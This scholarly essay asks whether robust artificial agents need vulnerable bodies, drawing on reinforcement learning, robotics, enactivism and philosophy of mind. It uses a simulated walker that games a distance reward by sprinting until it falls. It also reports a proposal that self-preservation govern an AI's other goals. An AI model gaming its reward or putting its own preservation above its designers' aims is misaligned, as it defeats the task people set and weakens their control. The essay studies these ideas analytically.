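# Embodied cognition and the robustness of artificial agents

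## Learned agents, robustness and the case for a body

Embodied cognition is a family of views in philosophy, psychology and robotics on which intelligence depends on the body as well as on the brain or program that controls it. In one branch of the family, some philosophers, biologists and roboticists think that animals' exposure to injury, starvation and death explains much of their skill in a changing world. Artificial agents mostly lack this exposure. When a simulated robot falls over in training, the software restarts the task with the robot undamaged. The question is whether an agent needs a body that can come to harm to cope with a changing world.

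An agent here means any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A learned agent learns how to choose them from data or from trial and error. Much of the dispute is about agents trained by reinforcement learning, and a good deal of it is about how that method handles failure.

### A walker that can fall

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers often train agents on simulated bodies. *Walker2D*, a task in the public software library Gymnasium, uses a flat two-legged figure with seven rigid parts and six hinges. Every eight thousandths of a second, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the figure's posture and speed, and the agent returns six numbers that set the turning force at each hinge. The agent's policy is the rule that converts the 17 numbers into the six. It is usually a neural network, and its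 outputs are close to random early in training, so the figure soon collapses.

Suppose the designer gives this walker one point for every metre it covers. After each batch of attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more points become more likely. Each attempt, called an episode, lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. It ends early if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres or tips more than one radian (about 57 degrees) from upright. A fall is thus a terminal state, after which the agent can do nothing more in that episode. The simulator then resets the figure, putting it back on its feet with a tiny random nudge, and the next episode begins as if nothing had happened.

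The quantity that training maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most training weights that sum by a discount factor, written γ, a number slightly below 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a metre gained 100 steps from now counts for about 37 per cent as much as a metre gained immediately, and one gained 500 steps from now, after four seconds of walking, counts for less than one per cent as much.

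A careful policy that walks at 2 metres per second and stays up for the full eight seconds earns 16 points. A reckless one that runs at 4 metres per second and falls at step 600 earns 19.2. If we ignore the discount, training will favour the reckless policy. The only penalty for its fall is the loss of the 12.8 points it would have earned at the same speed in the 3.2 seconds before the scheduled reset. Discounting makes this penalty even smaller, because it reduces the value of the lost points.

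Gymnasium's actual scoring is more favorable to the careful policy. The reward for each step is the current speed plus 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for effort. The careful policy earns 3 per step for 1,000 steps and the reckless one earns 5 per step for 600, so both total 3,000 before the effort penalty. This scoring still includes no penalty for the fall itself.

Falls still affect training, since a lower total reward makes the actions that led to it less likely. But they do the agent no lasting harm, because its simulated body is restored each time. A metal robot running the reckless policy might bend a knee and walk badly from then on.

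### Five kinds of robustness

An agent is robust if it still performs acceptably when conditions differ from those in training. Robustness includes at least five abilities, and an agent can have some without the others.

Robustness to shifted conditions is the ability to carry on when the surroundings change in some ordinary way, such as when a walker that learned on one floor meets a slippery one. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, includes wind, pushes, sensor noise, changes in friction and gravity, and delays between a decision and its execution. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) give the larger example of a driving policy that has learned only from American data and must drive in Britain without further training. They considered this exceedingly ambitious when they wrote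 the paper, although human drivers regularly make the switch with some discomfort.

Adversaries pose a harder problem because they search for weak spots. Random noise in the walker's sensors will mostly be harmless, but an adversary who can alter the same readings by the same small amount will pick the alteration that makes it fall. Language models face the same problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. Good average performance over thousands of random disturbances is therefore weak evidence that an agent will withstand one chosen by an adversary.

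Damage to the agent itself removes some of the equipment it would use to adapt. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to build such damage into a simulation: a counter that degrades the sensors as injuries accumulate, a joint that stops responding, a motor that weakens. A simulated walker would be tested on whether it can still move around with an ankle that no longer responds.

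The walker's episodes last eight seconds, but a working robot may run unattended for years, long enough for small problems to add up even if nothing striking happens. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot that finishes each task slightly faster by wearing its motors harder. The wear is negligible within one episode but compounds over the robot's life. Each task also starts from the state in which the previous one left the robot, because there is no reset in between.

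The remaining ability is robustness to events that no one could foresee. Lehman and colleagues define it as a capacity "to succeed or at least fail gracefully" in these novel situations, and connect it with Knightian uncertainty. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that no one can measure. Zebra mussels showed this kind of robustness when ships' ballast tanks carried them from Europe to the Great Lakes in the late 1980s and they thrived there, far outside the conditions in which they had evolved. An aeroplane carrying more fuel than its route requires is robust to a lesser degree, because the reserve helps in emergencies that nobody anticipated.

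The ability to generalise may not help an agent handle unforeseen events. For example, an agent that has learned to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness might meet an unknown species whose measurements resemble those of the edible kinds. It would classify the mushroom as food, when the sensible course is to leave it alone. Robustness to unforeseen events is also hard to test, because an experimenter who designs the test has already foreseen the event.

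An agent's success under one kind of change is poor evidence that it will succeed under another, even when both are ordinary shifts in conditions. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) divide a step of interaction into five parts that may change: the starting state, how the state gives rise to an observation, how hardware or software executes the policy, how the world responds to an action, and how reward follows. They ran three standard learning algorithms in a small grid world and also examined published benchmarks. The ranking of methods depended on which part changed, and no method was best throughout. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in observation or execution. This gap matters for arguments about bodies because a worn or broken sensor changes what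 an agent observes.

### The argument in three claims

The case for a vulnerable body comes down to this:

1. Vulnerability shapes adaptive behaviour in living things.
2. Learned agents exploit games and simulations because failure is free.
3. Robust agents therefore need vulnerable bodies.

An agent is vulnerable when events can damage its ability to sense, act, learn or continue. An exploit scores well by using a gap in the rules, the reward or the simulator instead of doing the intended task. The reckless policy is a mild example. The designer wanted the agent to walk but rewarded distance, so the agent learned to sprint until it fell.

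*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026), an essay that reads machine learning through the philosopher Martin Heidegger, draws an especially strong contrast between animals and learned agents. Shakeri argues that people fear a cliff because they can die, whereas a reinforcement learner has "infinite lives" and so "calculates without stakes". Shakeri offers this as an account of what kind of thing such a system is, not as a rival to the usual causal explanations of failure, such as badly specified objectives. The essay advises engineers to treat AI as an instrument and to leave decisions with irreversible consequences to people, who can suffer for their mistakes. So one can accept that animals have stakes and machines have none without concluding that machines should be made vulnerable.

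Christov-Moore and colleagues come much closer to that conclusion. They start from what they call sensitivity, the capacity of the surroundings to alter an agent's sensors, motors or policy. An agent with little sensitivity is safe from harm, but it also has little capacity to change dramatically when the world changes. Greater sensitivity makes both improvement and injury possible, a trade-off they regard as fundamental. They conclude only that mortal agents that keep learning "may offer efficient robustness". In this argument vulnerability accompanies flexibility, so it remains uncertain whether vulnerability itself contributes to robustness.

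Even if vulnerability shapes animal behaviour and failure without consequences breeds exploits, those claims cover only organisms and certain kinds of training. To conclude that every possible robust agent must be vulnerable, we also need the premise that nothing else can serve the same function. The equivalent premise about flight would be false, because birds need to flap to stay up but aircraft do not.

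The walker shows how the premise can fail in a simple case. If a fall loses the walker 4 points, again ignoring the discount, the reckless policy's score drops to 15.2, below the careful policy's 16. The penalty removes the exploit's advantage, but the simulated body remains indestructible. A body can also be vulnerable while failure carries no penalty. A designer could give the walker a knee that breaks for the rest of the episode, and the reset would mend it a few seconds later. Christov-Moore and colleagues guard against this by counting an agent as mortal only if it can enter states from which no outside reset can retrieve it.

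A defender of the missing premise can fairly reply that the designer had to think of falling before penalizing it. Lehman and colleagues similarly object that most robust training methods require the experimenter to specify in advance what may vary. Penalties and varied practice can prepare an agent for slippery floors, known types of damage and, within limits, attack, but it is not obvious that they prepare it for events the experimenter did not anticipate. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for unforeseen events, and perhaps for long operation, where short episodes and heavy discounting can keep harm that builds up slowly out of the score.

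Lehman and colleagues offer a rival to the view that organisms are robust because their bodies are vulnerable. They credit evolution, which they describe as a process of diversifying and filtering. Lineages differ in how they survive, other organisms keep creating new situations, and the lineages that fail die out. On this account, a mouse's general fear of open spaces reflects the fate of countless earlier animals more than anything that has happened to that mouse. Death is essential to the process because it is the filter. But engineers can also filter, by discarding programs that fail, and Lehman and colleagues see nothing in principle that prevents machine learning from doing so. It would be a stretch to say that the risk of being deleted gives a program a vulnerable body.

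How plausible it is that robust agents need bodies depends on what counts as a body. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a paper about emotional dispositions in machines, argues that artificial embodiment need not copy mammalian physiology. A draining battery, a damaged sensor or an irreversible task failure could serve, provided that it regulates the system's behaviour and doesn't merely appear in a text description. The paper applies this standard to emotion, not robustness, but someone who argues that robust agents need bodies could define a body just as broadly. Embodiment has at least four senses, ranging from being physically realised to being alive. On a broad reading, a battery gauge that guides the controller might be enough, and many engineers would readily accept that robust agents need a body in this sense. On the strictest reading, which requires a living body, no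 ordinary machine could count as robust, however well it performed.

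## What it means for an agent to be embodied

The idea that intelligence depends on a body entered AI as a criticism of the field's main approach in the 1960s, which was to write programs that applied explicit rules to symbols. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Heidegger, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that such programs could not capture everyday skill, because much of it is know-how that people acquire through their bodies and could never fully write down. For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to state the rules for doing so.

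Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, applied a similar doubt to robot design. A typical mobile robot of the time built an internal model of the room, planned a route through the model and only then moved. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described robots with no central model. They ran several simple behaviours in parallel, each of which linked sensing directly to action. In one robot, one behaviour steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. As Anna Jordanous recounts in a historical essay also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks denied that he rejected all internal representation, though critics often read him that way. He objected to the assumption that a robot needs an objective model in which it identifies each object and tracks it over time.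 In a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he named embodiment and situatedness as two cornerstones of his approach. Situatedness means dealing with the world directly instead of through an abstract description.

In the same year the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published *The Embodied Mind*, which tied cognition to the biology of organisms. On their view, what an animal can do affects what it perceives, and its perceptions guide its actions, so it does not passively receive a picture of a ready-made world. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) belongs to this tradition and treats cognition as "effective action", meaning action that keeps the agent in existence and able to develop.

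In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard emphasize the body's shape and materials. For example, a soft fingertip moulds itself to a cup, so the brain does not have to work out every point of contact.

### Four senses of embodiment

These authors had different things in mind when they wrote about bodies. At least four senses of embodiment are in use:

- Physical realisation means that some physical object carries out the system's processing.
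- A closed loop of sensing and acting means that the system's actions change its surroundings, those changes affect what it senses next, and what it senses affects its next action.
- A working body has a structure that does part of the control. Its shape, weight or material produces useful behaviour that a controller would otherwise have to compute.
- A living body produces and maintains itself. Its processes keep rebuilding the parts on which those same processes depend.

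Six systems show how far these senses come apart.

| System | Physical realisation | Closed loop | Working body | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | Only during a game | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | In older, mechanical models | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Simulated walker | Yes, as a running computer | Yes, inside the simulator | Yes, inside the simulator | No |
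| Language-model agent with tools | Yes | Yes, through software | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a chess program plays a game, each move changes the board and so affects the position it receives next. This feedback loop is absent when the program only analyses a single position. A thermostat's loop runs all the time, since the heating it switches on warms the air it measures. In many older thermostats, the body also determines when to switch on the heating, without any calculation. A strip of two metals bends as the room cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other, and the bending closes an electrical contact. A round robot vacuum cleaner benefits less from its shape, which lets it turn on the spot in a corner without catching on the walls.

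The walker in *Walker2D* has legs only in the sense that a simulator calculates how legs of a given length and weight would move. These legs still affect control, because changing their proportions changes what the policy has to learn.

The gut bacterium *E. coli* is embodied in every sense. It swims by using motors to rotate long helical filaments. When all the motors turn one way, the filaments wind into a bundle that pushes the cell forward. When some motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles into a new direction. The cell tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it drifts towards the food. The cell needs no further steering, because the shape of the filaments converts a reversed motor into a change of course. It also makes its own filaments, motors and membrane.

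Vernon and colleagues call this self-production constitutive autonomy. They distinguish it from behavioural autonomy, which is the extent to which an agent sets its own goals and copes with an uncertain world. A vacuum cleaner that finds its own charging dock has a little behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy, because it cannot produce a new brush when the old one wears out. Similarly, a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room but works just as well if the room freezes, whereas an animal must regulate its own temperature and energy levels to survive.

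The most disputed case is the language-model agent, a language model that can run commands, search files or use other software. It might run a command, read the error message and try a different command, which closes the loop between perception and action without any moving parts. Oren Etzioni defended software agents long before they were built on language models. His reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for research on complete agents in real environments. He pointed out that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them need less money and expertise than experiments with robots.

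In her master's thesis, *An Eye for an 'I'*, Miller (2025) also defines embodiment through the ability to sense and manipulate the world, but she expects physical equipment to make artificial agents more capable. She gives the example of a program that had learned the Atari game *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at targets. When researchers moved the paddle slightly up the screen, the program struggled, while people adapted almost at once. Miller suggests that people found this easy because their hands and eyes were still making familiar movements, whereas for the program it was like operating a hand a metre from its usual place. A constant body may well help, but the human players also had years of experience with other objects and games, so the example doesn't show how much of their advantage came from having the same hands.

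Some senses of embodiment could explain more about robustness than others. Physical realisation can't explain it, because even the most brittle program is physically realised. A closed loop is not enough either, because the simulated walker has one and may still fall on its first slippery floor. If bodies make agents robust, the explanation must be a working body, a living body or some further feature such as vulnerability.

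### Embodiment by degrees

Christov-Moore and colleagues treat embodiment as a matter of degree. In their account, an agent is more embodied when it has greater sensitivity, which is the extent to which the world can alter its sensors, its policy and its actuators (the parts that carry out its actions).

On this account, even an ordinary simulated agent is partly embodied. Training changes only the walker's policy. A fall cannot distort its sensor readings, weaken its hinges or change its learning algorithm. A designer could make the agent more embodied by requiring it to collect a resource to keep its eyesight sharp, so that the world could alter its sensors. If it could also grow or lose limbs, the world could alter its actuators too. Christov-Moore and colleagues place living organisms at the extreme because physical events can reconfigure every part of them, sometimes drastically.

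Engineers often freeze a policy once training ends, after which the world can no longer change the network's weights. By this account, the walker is then less embodied than it was in training, although its body and the floor are the same. It can still keep some sensitivity to the world, because Christov-Moore and colleagues also count changes in a network's temporary internal state. A language-model agent with fixed weights is sensitive in this way to the text it reads. If it has permission to delete one of its own tools, its surroundings can also affect its means of acting.

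To be useful, the measure would have to record how many ways the world can modify an agent and leave it working. If any possible damage counted, a chess program running on a laptop would be about as embodied as a bacterium, since a spilled cup of coffee can end the game. How easily an agent breaks would indicate little about how adaptable it is. A bacterium's surroundings constantly alter what it senses and how it moves, while engineers design a laptop so that warmth, vibration and dust make no difference to the program until the machine fails.

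### Bodies that do part of the work

The clearest evidence that a body can produce behavior without a controller comes from passive-dynamic walkers, which are jointed legs that walk down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or computer. Gravity supplies the energy, each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and the lengths and weights of the parts determine the gait, which can look strikingly human. Tad McGeer developed the idea in the late 1980s, and *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes the first such machine with two legs and knees that could move in three dimensions.

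A passive walker stops on level ground because nothing replaces the energy it loses at each step. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that use small power sources in place of gravity. All three walked on level ground with less control and less energy than other powered robots. According to Machine Design's *They walk like men*, Honda's Asimo, the best-known humanoid robot of the time, actively controlled every joint angle at all times, which required very precise and fast motors. A passive walker's body provides much of this control mechanically, but only for the gait that suits it. It can absorb a small disturbance, but a staircase requires movements that the slope and pendulum motion do not produce.

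The walkers show that a good body can reduce the need for control. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, asked whether it can also make control easier to learn. They ran a simulated evolution of bodies in which each body had to learn to move by reinforcement learning. A body consisted of a sphere for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, joined by motorised hinges. Each run began with 576 differently built bodies and proceeded as follows:

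1. Each body received a neural network with random settings and trained for 5 million steps. Its average reward near the end of training was its fitness.
2. The program picked four bodies at random and chose the fittest as a parent.
3. It copied the parent's body with a mutation, such as an extra limb, a longer limb or a stiffer range of motion at a joint.
4. The child trained from scratch, so it inherited its parent's body but nothing its parent had learned.
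5. The program added the child to the population and removed the oldest member, regardless of fitness.

Each run trained about 4,000 bodies over about ten generations. Separate runs took place on flat ground, on rough ground with hills, steps and rubble, and on the same rough ground with a box to push to a target.

Within ten generations, the most successful lineages took half as long on average to reach a fixed level of performance. In one lineage on flat ground, the eighth-generation body matched its first-generation ancestor's final performance in a fifth of the time. Selection had rewarded only performance at the end of training, so faster learning was a by-product. Gupta and colleagues relate this to the Baldwin effect, a conjecture from the 1890s that evolution can gradually make skills easy or innate that earlier generations took a long time to learn.

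The researchers also tested the bodies on tasks they had not evolved for. They took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for eight tasks, including patrolling, climbing an incline and manipulating a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment outperformed those from flat ground on seven of the eight. When the researchers cut training to a fifth of the original amount, bodies from both rough environments outperformed the flat-ground bodies on all eight.

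Their explanation is that evolution found bodies that make better use of physics. Later bodies were more stable when left alone and used less energy per unit of mass, although selection did not reward energy efficiency. Agents whose bodies used less energy also tended to learn faster. These correlations make the explanation plausible but don't prove it. Another experiment suggests that the body accounts for only part of such gains. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* measures what it calls morphological intelligence as a robot's performance after learning minus its performance before. The gain from learning grew over the generations when robots inherited evolved bodies. It also grew, though more slowly, when the experimenters gave each new robot a random body and let it inherit only its controller.

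Gupta and colleagues' results support the claim that a body can help an agent cope with new tasks, but not the claim that the body must be vulnerable. The simulated bodies never wear out or break a limb, and they leave the population because of age, regardless of performance. The benefits came from the bodies' shape, and engineers obtained them by selecting among designs.

### Whether thinking needs a body

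The walkers and the evolved bodies had to move, so their physical form predictably mattered. A bolder tradition holds that thought and language also depend on the body. Some of its members conclude that language models cannot think, because genuine thought requires senses, which the models lack.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the claim that all thought requires senses. He imagines a pure thinker, a being that has never been able to sense anything and lacks even mental imagery. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Since we can conceive of such a being without apparent contradiction, Chalmers concludes that it is possible unless someone finds a hidden obstacle. One of several potential obstacles he considers is the thesis that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes, but he thinks the evidence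 supports this only for some thinking. A person's concept of red plausibly involves sensory representation, but there is little reason to think that the concept of two must.

A pure thinker could not fully grasp redness, pain or loudness, and arguably not walking or dancing either. A being that could also read and write could grasp more, because words would connect it to things other people have encountered. For example, it could think about Barack Obama after reading about him, much as most people do. Chalmers considers this being a better comparison for a language model than the pure thinker, though he does not claim that language models actually think.

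An opponent can deny that conceivability is a good guide to possibility, and Chalmers offers a brief overview rather than a decisive proof. His concessions matter more for the question of robustness. He grants that a pure thinker could not fully have practical know-how, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. Dreyfus's point about skill therefore still holds, even if a disembodied being could do mathematics.

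Chalmers also asks whether senses improve thinking even when they are not necessary for it. In language models the improvement looked small. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image input, and the two versions scored about the same on standardised exams. Other researchers found that models trained only on text represent colours and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern as models trained on images. Brief further training can also adapt a text model's representations to control physical actions. Chalmers suggests that text may supply much of the background understanding that Dreyfus thought required a body. But people with bodies wrote that text, so the model may be getting the benefits of embodiment second-hand. Chalmers acknowledges that this is still an indirect sort of sensory grounding.

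Evidence that the human body takes part in understanding language is less secure than it once seemed. A well-known example is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. They found that people respond faster when their hand moves in the same direction as the action in a sentence. After reading "Art handed you the pen", participants were quicker to press a button near their body than one further away. The proposed explanation was that people understand the sentence by simulating the action in their motor system, which prepares the hand to move the same way. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, just under 9 per cent of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds.

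Morey, Kaschak, Glenberg and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. Participants held down a central key while they listened to a sentence. If the sentence made sense, they released the key and pressed another one nearer to or further from the body, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The team had decided in advance that an effect below 2.5 per cent would be negligible. They analysed data from 1,278 people and found an average effect close to zero, with no reliable effect in any single laboratory. For native English speakers, the 95 per cent confidence interval was −0.6 to +0.4 per cent.

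*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, defends embodied language by pointing out that participants' results clustered around two peaks in almost every laboratory. Some people showed the predicted effect and others the reverse, so the average could hide an influence of the body in both groups. The paper also notes that the procedure was complicated, since participants had to decide on every trial whether to respond and in which direction. These points leave open the possibility that sentences affect movement, but they do not support the original finding that a match between sentence and movement speeds people up. To support the new interpretation, researchers would need to predict beforehand who will show which pattern.

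Morey and colleagues draw a limited conclusion. Their result weakens the evidence from this kind of experiment, but their study did not test the evidence from brain imaging and other behavioural methods, which also suggests that the motor system is active during language comprehension. The result has no bearing on walking machines, because the body's contribution to walking does not depend on a theory of meaning.

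### Having a body and being embodied

In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that embodiment matters a great deal, but that the robots usually described as embodied do not have it.

They first argue that physical movement is not special. A robot that pushes a cup learns what pushing does, but a stationary program could in principle learn the same thing from a large enough set of recordings. The robot might need less data, which is a practical advantage but not evidence of a different kind of intelligence. Machines that don't move can also act on the world. A language model that influences how people use words takes part in a linguistic version of the loop between sensing and acting.

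On this view, robots lack any role in determining what they are. Designers decide what a robot can sense and do, and the robot's activity doesn't change those decisions. A machine with light sensors will not turn them into smoke detectors, however useful that would be. Living things, by contrast, acquire new senses and structures as they develop and evolve. Beaulieu and Kriegman call machines that copy the look and movement of life "glamour muscles" because they take no meaningful part in their own design, function and maintenance. The bodies that Gupta and colleagues evolved would not meet this standard either, because evolution could change their limbs only through a list of mutations that the researchers had fixed in advance.

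In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution by passing electric current through it. He gave more current to the threads whose output showed a response to sound. The threads that grew and persisted became sensitive to vibration, although Pask had not designed any component to detect sound. This was possible because the threads had no fixed function and their growth depended on what they did.

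Most electronic devices suffer no lasting consequences from running out of power. A phone gives increasingly urgent warnings as its battery runs down, but if its owner ignores them, it will still work normally after a charge the next day. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that the warnings do not make the phone care about its battery. Their standard for embodiment is stricter than that of *Functional Emotion Without Character*, under which a battery that regulated behaviour could count. But it does not require movement, so a program that cannot move through space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

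Their argument that legs or wheels are not enough for embodiment is persuasive, but it is less persuasive as a way to build robust machines. They admit that a machine open to modification by arbitrary events is also more likely to stop working. Apart from organisms, their main example of the benefit is Pask's threads, which acquired a sense that Pask himself had chosen to reward. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, measured gains on new tasks using closed, carefully specified bodies.

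Beaulieu and Kriegman do not think that the risk of destruction is enough to make something embodied. Whirlpools and soufflés can fall apart, but nobody considers them intelligent. They argue that the risk can shape behaviour only in a system that has reasons to prevent its own disintegration.

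## The argument that having something to lose makes behaviour adaptive

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tried to explain in purely mechanical terms how a system could come to hold itself together, decades before Beaulieu and Kriegman wrote about systems with reasons to prevent their own disintegration. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) treats the brain as an organ of survival, like the heart or the liver, and describes a machine he built to show how such an organ might learn. Later philosophers objected that machines of this kind have nothing to lose.

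### Ashby's homeostat

An animal lives only as long as certain internal quantities, which Ashby called essential variables, stay within limits. A man is unharmed if his hair goes from four inches long to one, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits, which physiologists call homeostasis. Sweating and shivering do this without learning, but Ashby applied the definition to learned behaviour too. A kitten that meets an open fire for the first time may paw at it, walk into it or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs off when it flares up.

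Something in the kitten's brain must have changed, and Ashby wanted to know how it could change for the better without a teacher. His answer was the homeostat, an electrical machine with four connected units:

1. Each unit carries a magnet on a pivot. The magnet's angle from its central position plays the part of an essential variable.
2. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to this angle, and the current pushes their magnets. A movement in one unit therefore comes back to it through the others.
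3. Settings in each unit fix the strength and direction of every push. Some combinations of settings cancel a disturbance, so the magnets return to the centre. Others amplify it, and the magnets swing away ever faster.
4. When a magnet has swung about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a rotary switch steps to its next position, which gives that unit new settings. Ashby took many of the values from a table of random numbers.
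5. The switch keeps stepping until some combination brings the magnet back. The relay then opens, and the machine keeps those settings.

The four switches had 25 positions each, which made 390,625 combinations. No part of the machine compared them or predicted their effects.

In one trial, Ashby reversed a connection in a single unit, and its magnet became unstable. The first new setting happened to steady it. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also tried complications he had not thought of while building the machine, such as joining two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, then reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new settings depended on the fibre.

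Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary automatic pilot connected to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round. The automatic pilot would respond to a small roll by making it worse, and would keep doing so. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but a large enough roll would trigger new settings.

The homeostat coped, on a very small scale, with a change that its builder had not foreseen, even though it was not vulnerable. A magnet that reached 45 degrees closed a relay but suffered no damage. Ashby thought that an animal's nervous system must likewise start to change before the essential variables reach the limits of life, or the animal would die before it had tried anything. On his account, a warning drives adaptation, and an engineer can build a warning into a machine that cannot be harmed.

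The design's weakness is that it searches blindly. If 20 connections each had an even chance of being right, and all of them had to be right at once, the machine would need about a million tries on average, whereas a kitten beside a fire could survive very few failures.

### Why feedback seemed not to be enough

Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that cybernetics could not account for purpose. His example was a torpedo that senses its target and corrects its course, which he doubted could have a purpose of its own. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, draw on his distinction between feedback machines and organisms. A feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism has to keep going because "to be going is its very existence".

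Jonas traced this difference to metabolism. A body constantly replaces its matter, so it does not depend on any particular atoms but does need a steady supply of new ones. He called this condition needful freedom. Because an organism must find its supplies outside itself, it has to turn towards the world, and it has at least one concern, which is to go on living.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo built on this tradition but noticed that self-production alone does not allow for degrees, because a cell either goes on producing itself or does not. By that standard, every event that fails to kill the cell is equally good for it, and a mild poisoning is no worse than a meal. In 2005 he proposed that living things must also have what he called adaptivity. The conditions in which an organism can live form a region with a boundary. An adaptive organism can tell, at least when it is near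 the boundary, whether it is moving closer or further away. If it is moving closer, it acts to stop or reverse the trend before it reaches the boundary.

A lizard at 38 degrees has a different problem if it is warming than if it is cooling. *E. coli* responds to trends when it swims towards food, whereas the homeostat reacts only once a magnet has reached a fixed angle.

Di Paolo and other writers in this tradition also describe living systems as precarious, meaning they fall apart unless they keep acting to maintain themselves. In a cell, for example, metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals of metabolism from drifting away, so neither would last long without the other.

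Froese and Ziemke use these ideas to argue that a closed loop of sensing and acting is necessary for an agent to have goals of its own, but not sufficient. If a designer gives a robot two extra inputs, labelled "hunger" and "thirst", that alter its behaviour, an observer may say the robot drinks because it is thirsty. Froese and Ziemke regard this as a metaphor, because the inputs mean hunger and thirst only to the observer. They also discuss an imaginary robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure, but it would make no difference to the robot. An experimenter cannot add or cancel a bacterium's need for food in this way.

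The same objection applies to reward in reinforcement learning. The designer of the simulated walker could just as easily reward it for falling over, and training would then produce a policy that makes it fall.

Froese and Ziemke belong to the enactive tradition that began with *The Embodied Mind*. They propose that an enactive machine would have to produce and maintain its own identity, and regulate its interactions with the world to remain viable. They call self-production the "hard problem" of enactive AI. A designer who assembles an agent, or who specifies the bodies that simulated evolution can select, has already decided what the agent is. Designers would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself.

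They expect a practical benefit, which they call holistic robustness. Ordinary homeostasis protects a few variables but not the mechanism that protects them. The homeostat, for example, could steady its magnets but not mend a burnt-out relay. An organism's activity also maintains the parts that do the regulating. This would be valuable in a damaged machine that no mechanic can reach. It would less obviously help an undamaged machine recognise an unfamiliar danger.

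### Caring, and whose goals a machine pursues

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland similarly complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". To follow an ordinary story, a reader has to grasp why a character feels ashamed or keeps a promise to their own disadvantage. Haugeland thought only someone who cares about who they are and how their own life is going could do this. His idea of a stake is broader than Jonas's, since a person may risk death to keep their self-respect. It is also harder to build into a robot, because protecting its battery would not give the robot self-respect.

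Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) ask whose goals these are. They propose that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal that governs its others. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, illustrates their worry with a machine that does its designer's task well, recognising threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time, but does nothing to protect itself from being damaged by one, as even the simplest animals would.

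A programmer could tell a robot to back away from dogs, but that would not protect it from a falling branch. Hoping for a more general solution, Man and Damasio suggest making robots from soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and respond before the damage spread. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think such a robot "might creatively solve the challenges that it encounters", so its designers would not have to prepare it for each one. They say that in people, feelings express the state of the body and help to regulate behaviour. They predict that their machines would have an equivalent of feelings and work better across a range of environments. Man and Damasio's article is a proposal, though they later tested part of it in an experiment with Hartmut Neven.

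The proposal combines a body that can come to harm with the ability to sense that harm. People born unable to feel pain show how important this sensing is. Their bodies are no easier to injure than anyone else's, but they often suffer burns, broken bones and damaged joints because they miss the warnings. A soft robot without sensors would likewise be unable to detect harm to its body.

### From need to relevance

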